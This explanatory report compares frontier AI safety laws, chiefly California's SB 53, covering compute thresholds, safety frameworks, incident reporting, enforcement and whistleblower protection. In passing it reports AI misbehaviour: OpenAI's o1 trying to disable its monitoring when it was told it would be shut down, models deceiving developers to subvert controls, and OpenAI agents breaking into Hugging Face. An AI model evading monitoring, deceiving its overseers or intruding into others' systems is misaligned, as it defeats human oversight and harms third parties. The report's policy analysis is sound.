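# Safety testing and disclosure duties for frontier AI developers: California compared with the EU and other national regimes

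## Background: training compute, safety tests and types of legal duty

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for severe risks and disclose what they find. Here, a developer is the company that trains a model, not the businesses that build products on it or the people who use those products. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The European Union has applied comparable duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and South Korea and China also have rules. The US federal government, the United Kingdom and Japan rely mainly on voluntary arrangements.

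### Why governments single out a few developers

A developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do. Its staff see which dangerous tasks the model managed in tests, what went wrong during training, and how colleagues use the model before release. Customers and officials see only the finished product and what the company chooses to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, compares this with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with good accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the companies did about those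 risks, and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. Some developers acknowledge that outsiders know little. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published figures on its own research, begins by acknowledging that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs.

This kind of secrecy is common in industry, and for many products the law makes the company pay only after harm occurs. That is a poor remedy for the harms that concern lawmakers here, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a large cyberattack, or a model that acts outside its developer's control. Bommasani and colleagues call the possible harms severe and in some cases irreversible, and add that experts disagree about how likely they are. To address this disagreement, they propose policies that produce evidence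 by having developers disclose what they know and giving outsiders the means to check it.

Only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep working at the frontier, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A law can therefore bind those firms and exempt start-ups, provided it has a way to tell them apart.

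### Training compute

Most of the laws distinguish frontier models from others by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers call each operation, a single addition or multiplication, a FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed. Developers can estimate training compute before training ends, but whether it is a good guide to danger is disputed.

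Two quantities largely determine it. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and its training tokens are the word fragments from which it learns. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard approximation for large language models in which every parameter works on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

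Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations used in training, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

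Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but little more than a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The developer could train the same network on 41 trillion tokens and stay just below California's threshold.

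A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip that peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate. With those values, training the model above would take about 20 million chip-hours, or roughly seven and a half weeks on 16,000 chips. The Commission accepts either method if the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30%.

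The 6 × P × D formula fits pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but it leaves out much of the computation that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce highly graded attempts. Generating each token of these attempts takes about two operations per parameter, and D excludes those tokens if it counts only the pretraining text. For the example model, generating a trillion tokens of attempts adds 8 × 10^23 operations, not including those used to update the parameters.

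The omission matters more now that developers have changed their methods. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of ever larger pretraining runs to 2018–2023 and describes a shift since then towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A measure that stops at pretraining therefore misses abilities relevant to safety laws. Estimating compute from hardware use also requires care. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, assumes that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15–35% in pretraining. A developer that applied its pretraining rate to every chip-hour would probably overstate the total.

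For its top tier of models, the Commission asks for cumulative compute, meaning all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs taught the new one. Some borderline cases require judgment. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that follows the EU's hardware method, counts the 32 chips that ran a grading model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. Cumulative compute excludes computation after training, when a model may answer a question better by spending longer on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds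 do not address this computation.

### Dangerous-capability tests

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure what the resulting model can do when someone tries to use it for harm, which may be very different from how it behaves with ordinary users.

Evaluators cannot safely let a volunteer build a weapon, so they test the model on substitute tasks, such as answering troubleshooting questions from a biology laboratory or attacking a practice computer network with planted security flaws. They try to draw out the model's best performance, for example by giving it software tools and repeated attempts, or by using a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies by a nonprofit that itself tests models, found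 that the policies called for this kind of effort, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. To interpret a score, evaluators need a baseline, such as the results of people working with only a search engine, and a threshold above which the developer has said it will treat the model as dangerous.

Success in such a test is much stronger evidence than failure, because a model that breaks into the practice network has some ability to break into networks, while a model that fails may have an ability that the testers did not find a way to bring out. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the public may read tests before release as assurances of safety, which they are not. Results are also difficult to compare between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes this to differences in methods, baselines and reporting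 formats. It adds that developers have mostly tested the standard public version of a model and have given less consistent attention to programs that give selected users special access.

Evaluators also examine what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. In one test, they led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases.

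### Safety frameworks and system cards

OpenAI disclosed that 5% figure in o1's system card, a document about one model that the developer usually publishes at release. A system card typically describes the model and its intended uses, reports safety test results, and explains which safeguards the company added. It may also name outside testers. System cards vary a good deal in length and candor because for years companies decided for themselves what to include.

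A company writes its safety framework for its models in general, before it knows what its next model will be able to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes frameworks as processes for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk capability threshold, which then triggers specific assessments and safeguards. For instance, a company might commit that once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters on biology questions and stronger protection against theft of its weights, the files that store its parameters. The policies METR compared also set conditions for halting development or deployment.

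An outsider can compare the framework, which gives the threshold, with the system card, which should show how close the model came to it and what the company did about it. This works only if the framework is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, treats their wording as increasingly important because legislation now draws on the frameworks.

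### Internal and third-party evaluation

Most of the evidence in a system card comes from internal evaluation, in which the developer's employees test the company's own model. Outside testers seldom get the same early versions of the model, full technical access or time. But the employees work for a company that wants to release the model. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped draft the EU's code of practice, has said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

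Third-party evaluation means testing by someone outside the company, but Bommasani and colleagues reserve the term for evaluators without commercial ties to the developer and classify paid contractors separately. The distinction affects how far a result can be trusted, because a contractor may have three days with the model and a contract that lets the company veto publication. A reader told only that "external experts" tested the model cannot know this. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose how long evaluators had access, how deep that access was, who paid, and what the evaluators may say.

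Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so independent researchers also risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal protection. Anthropic has since announced that it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, which is one argument for putting third-party evaluation into law.

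### Four duties and two ways to enforce them

The law can impose four duties on a developer: to test its models, to publish information, to report to the government, and to act on what it finds. Many statutes combine these duties, but each can exist without the others.

A duty to test requires the developer to examine a model for certain risks. The EU AI Act imposes this duty on developers of top-tier models and lets them use internal or external evaluators. A duty to publish requires the developer to make documents such as its safety framework public, but on its own it leaves the choice of tests to the developer. If the law also penalizes a company for departing from what it has published, the company's promises become binding. Critics call disclosure that changes nothing "transparency washing", and Bommasani and colleagues agree that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability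 nor redress.

Reports to government can include information that can't go in a public document, such as trade secrets or the details of a security flaw. They can also be more timely, since officials receive an incident report within days of a problem, when the system card may already be months old.

A duty to act is the most demanding type because it affects the decision to release a model or keep it running. It may require safeguards proportionate to the risk, or forbid release until they are in place. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

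In attorney-general enforcement, a state's chief law officer investigates a suspected violation and sues the developer, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law and what it must pay. In administrative enforcement, a public authority makes those decisions itself without first filing a lawsuit, and the developer can challenge them in court afterwards. The European Commission, for example, can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

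### Common origins

Much of this vocabulary dates from a few months in 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report to the federal government. President Donald Trump later revoked the order, but CSIS finds that its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and that EU negotiators used it as a benchmark. Days after Biden signed the order, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that it had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit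 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments. The number of signatories later rose to 20. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for a company that breaks them. CSIS attributes the similarity between today's regimes more to the same companies, academics and campaign groups having worked on all of them at once than to the EU exporting its law.

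## California's SB 53: what developers must publish and report

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, went much further than SB 53, the current law. The 2024 bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards and could have changed by regulation which models the law covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

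Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not people were using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

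After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published a year after SB 53 passed, describes how this works. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced that he had expanded his existing bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

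The expanded bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had removed that duty by early September to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

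### Two tiers of developer

The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. Computation that a developer "intends to use" counts toward the threshold, so the law covers a company from the start of the training run, before the total passes 10^26.

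A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory's total includes the revenue of the corporate group it belongs to. An independent start-up that took in $400 million last year stays in the lower tier all this year, even if it spent billions on training.

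The compute count is cumulative, covering the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before releasing it. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer then applies another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to produce a successor, the successor's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

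This rule is much shorter than the European Commission's guidelines on the same subject. The statute gives no method of estimating compute and no margin of error, and does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. It also does not expressly cover a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model. Such a firm probably falls outside the act, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used", and a fine-tuner uses only a small part of the total.

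SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained with less is exempt whatever it can do. Newsom made that complaint about SB 1047, which had the same threshold; SB 53 changed the burden on developers of models above it. In the act's findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final act, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

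### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics. For example, OpenAI (2026) designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the company's public summary for the EU's code of practice.

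| Topic in the act | What OpenAI's framework contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | An approach informed by ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, among others |
| 2. Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses them | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control |
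| 3. Safeguards based on those assessments | Safeguards tailored to the model's capability and the way OpenAI releases it |
| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | A written justification for accepting the remaining risk, informed by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | A statement that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
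| 6. Updates to the framework, and the changes to a model that require new disclosures | An assessment of the framework every 12 months; possible lighter tests when OpenAI updates a model or suspects that its risks have changed |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, logging, continuous monitoring, and approval by more than one person |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | An internal plan for detection, investigation and outside reporting |
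| 9. Internal governance to ensure that the company carries out these processes | Compliance reviews, and board oversight of material changes to the framework |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | Coverage of internal models "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |

The capability thresholds are the most specific part of OpenAI's document. A model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice, defined as someone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations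 with preset scores that may signal a new tier. Staff then weigh the results against other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior, and reach what the company calls a holistic judgment.

An outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken these rules. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds sufficient safeguards, but its framework does not assign particular safeguards to particular tiers or define acceptable levels in terms that others could measure. The framework also covers internal use more narrowly than the act does. The act's tenth topic is catastrophic risk from internal use in general, including circumvention of oversight, while OpenAI's statement of scope extends to internal models only for circumvention of oversight, and only some of the time. It is debatable whether this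 satisfies the statute.

OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The division could matter in court because a large developer is liable if it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. A company might argue that a promise in its voluntary policy is not part of that framework. The state could answer that the act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which also describes the voluntary policies.

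Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, so a company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross and publish its reasons up to a month later. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, still sees value in the duty to publish changes, because companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies.

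### Transparency reports and internal-use summaries

A frontier developer in either tier must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report includes only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

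Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies the duty, so companies that already published system cards could keep using them. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act standardizes only the topics developers must cover. A developer could report that outside evaluators had some involvement but omit the terms of their access and pay, which Bommasani and colleagues wanted disclosed.

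The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A release to a few chosen customers therefore appears to count. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report. A model that only the developer's own staff use never requires a report, however capable it is.

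The act has a separate, confidential channel for those models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates responses to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the duty exists because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, when there is no transparency report. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Under the final act, the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The duty covers "any assessment" the developer has made, but the act does not fix how often or how thoroughly a developer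 must make one.

### False statements and redactions

The act forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The wording is broad enough to cover blog posts, interviews and claims about a voluntary safety policy, as well as the documents that the act requires. A late amendment exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be a violation. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

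A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The act creates no procedure for officials to review redactions when a developer makes them.

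### Critical safety incidents

The incident rules depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

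The last of these appears to exclude attacks under human supervision, such as a cyberattack in which criminals closely direct a model and cause $2 billion in damage. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

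Frontier developers in both tiers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require that harm has already occurred. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which on the natural reading means harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would ordinarily owe California no report under SB 53. The act's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include theft of weights that leads to property damage, but that definition does not govern developers' reports.

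A developer must report the remaining kind of incident even if no harm results. It occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in a test built to provoke that behavior, so a similar result from a frontier model today would not be reportable. A model that broke into another company's systems without deceiving its own developer would not meet this description either. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state considered the best-known intrusion of summer 2026, by OpenAI agents into the AI platform Hugging Face, to fall below the reporting threshold.

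Under the statute, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, which may be months after it happened. The synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering that risk. This warning need not go to the Office of Emergency Services, and according to the committee's analysis, the 15-day report is still due afterwards.

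The office's reporting form must cover the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend its report. The act does not specify how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident, and the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Under OpenAI's framework, staff make that decision as part of the company's response to the event.

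Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office has to review only developers' reports. It may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office may also designate a federal reporting regime that is at least as strict in substance, which developers could then follow instead.

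### What the act leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not prescribe a test, a testing method or a passing score. A developer must describe its approach to third-party evaluation and disclose the extent of that evaluation, but it does not have to hire an outside evaluator. It also does not need official approval to release a model, whatever its own tests have found. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

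Most of the act's force comes from requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will run a certain biology test before every release, it has a legal duty to run that test, even though the act does not prescribe it. A company that writes only that it may consult experts accepts almost no duty, which gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. In an early dispute over such wording, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied this and, according to Fortune (2026), said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework.

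The case for leaving so much open is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed, and present SB 53 as a way to generate the evidence that later rules will need. They count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports much of this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but no provision of the act lets it demand test data or examine a model, so the evidence the law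 generates is mostly selected by developers.

In August 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which is subject to SB 53, wanted the state to add rules to the law. On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asking state officials for advice on amending the state's AI safety laws. The options included independent verification of frameworks and transparency reports, auditors stationed inside large developers' laboratories, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incident broad enough to cover the recent losses of control.

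The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), go beyond that list. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals have not changed SB 53's duties, which remain as the legislature passed them in 2025. Newsom has signed a separate law, SB 813, that creates a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI models. The state must publish the criteria those organizations have to meet by 1 May 2027.

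## Enforcement by state attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois

Only California's attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, can collect SB 53's penalties, and he has to win a lawsuit to do so. The penalty clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or departs from its own safety framework. The court sets the penalty based on severity, up to $1 million per violation.

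The act does not define what counts as a single violation, although the total penalty depends on the number of violations. Suppose a company commits in its framework to a biology test before every release, then skips the test for three models. The state could plead three violations and seek up to $3 million. The company could argue that it committed only one violation, because it made one decision and broke one promise. The $1 million maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue.

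The clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the act sets no penalty for those that breach them. For example, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could hide a critical safety incident without owing a penalty under the clause.

California's Unfair Competition Law may fill part of this gap. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs use a breach of almost any other law as the "unlawful" practice. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the attorney general could argue that a small developer's breach of SB 53 is also unfair competition, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. This reading is plausible, but a court would have to accept it.

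SB 53's penalty clause authorizes only monetary penalties, so a judge cannot use it to order a developer to run a test, rewrite a framework or stop using a model. An attorney general who wants such an order has to sue under another law, as Bonta did in the first big case.

### The agencies that receive reports and give advice

The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries but cannot fine or sue a developer. It may forward incident reports to other state agencies, presumably including the attorney general's department, but the act does not require it to refer suspected violations. Before forwarding a report, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. If a report arrives on day 40 instead of day 15, only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

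The Department of Technology advises each year on the act's definitions but has no role in individual cases. In doing so, it must consider whether a company could know before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Outside verification matters for enforcement because a developer can contest whether its model passed 10^26 operations. The attorney general would have to prove that it did, mostly from the developer's own records, before a court could apply the act.

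### How the attorney general investigates

SB 53 gives the attorney general no new investigative powers, so he relies on those that California's Government Code gives the head of every state department. He can subpoena documents and witnesses and send a company written questions before filing a lawsuit, even without evidence of wrongdoing. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an investigative subpoena is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. If a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a court to order it to comply, and the company risks contempt if it defies the order.

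A subpoena can produce test results, internal messages and monitoring logs, but it does not ordinarily require a company to run a new test or give the state's experts a working copy of an unreleased model. The attorney general also has to know what to ask for. SB 53's public documents help somewhat, because a framework lists the assessments a company has promised. But if a company skips an assessment without disclosing it and publishes a vague summary, its own employees are the people most likely to know.

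### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee" who raises certain concerns, and from using a contract or policy to stop the employee from raising them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The employee can take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services.

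Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and show the disclosures and responses to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not show a report to a director it accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that prohibited retaliation contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety tester two weeks after she tells the attorney general that it skipped an assessment. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, a mediocre performance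 review probably won't be a sufficient defense. The company would need strong proof that it was going to dismiss her anyway, such as a decision recorded before her report.

A dismissed employee can also ask for a temporary order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

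The whistleblower protections apply only to a covered employee, defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of a team that tests for biological risks clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the training system and notices a model disabling its monitor may not, and a lawyer or salesperson who reads an alarming internal memo almost certainly doesn't. Late amendments also removed contractors, who could include paid outside testers, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press reported that such amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

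California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for violations of its own rules. Both laws use the same two-step burden of proof. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the protection of employees who report a breach of the law. Protection is narrower for warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 leaves so much to developers that a company can follow its own framework and still take a risk that alarms its staff. A covered employee may report that danger to the attorney general under SB 53, but an engineer outside the safety team would need a reasonable belief that the law had been broken.

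From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. The summary may give the first public indication of how often employees use the new protections.

### The first year of enforcement

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noted that OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The group read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its developer or evading its control. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

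OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and told Fortune that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. OpenAI believed from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

The Midas Project had a serious argument, because a company that can say after a release what its framework meant has not committed itself to much. But a court would probably have hesitated to penalize a company over a sentence with two reasonable readings. The attorney general has not announced a case over the allegation. A similar claim based on the Preparedness Framework would be harder to bring now that OpenAI has a separate framework for SB 53.

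Bonta's office moved much faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

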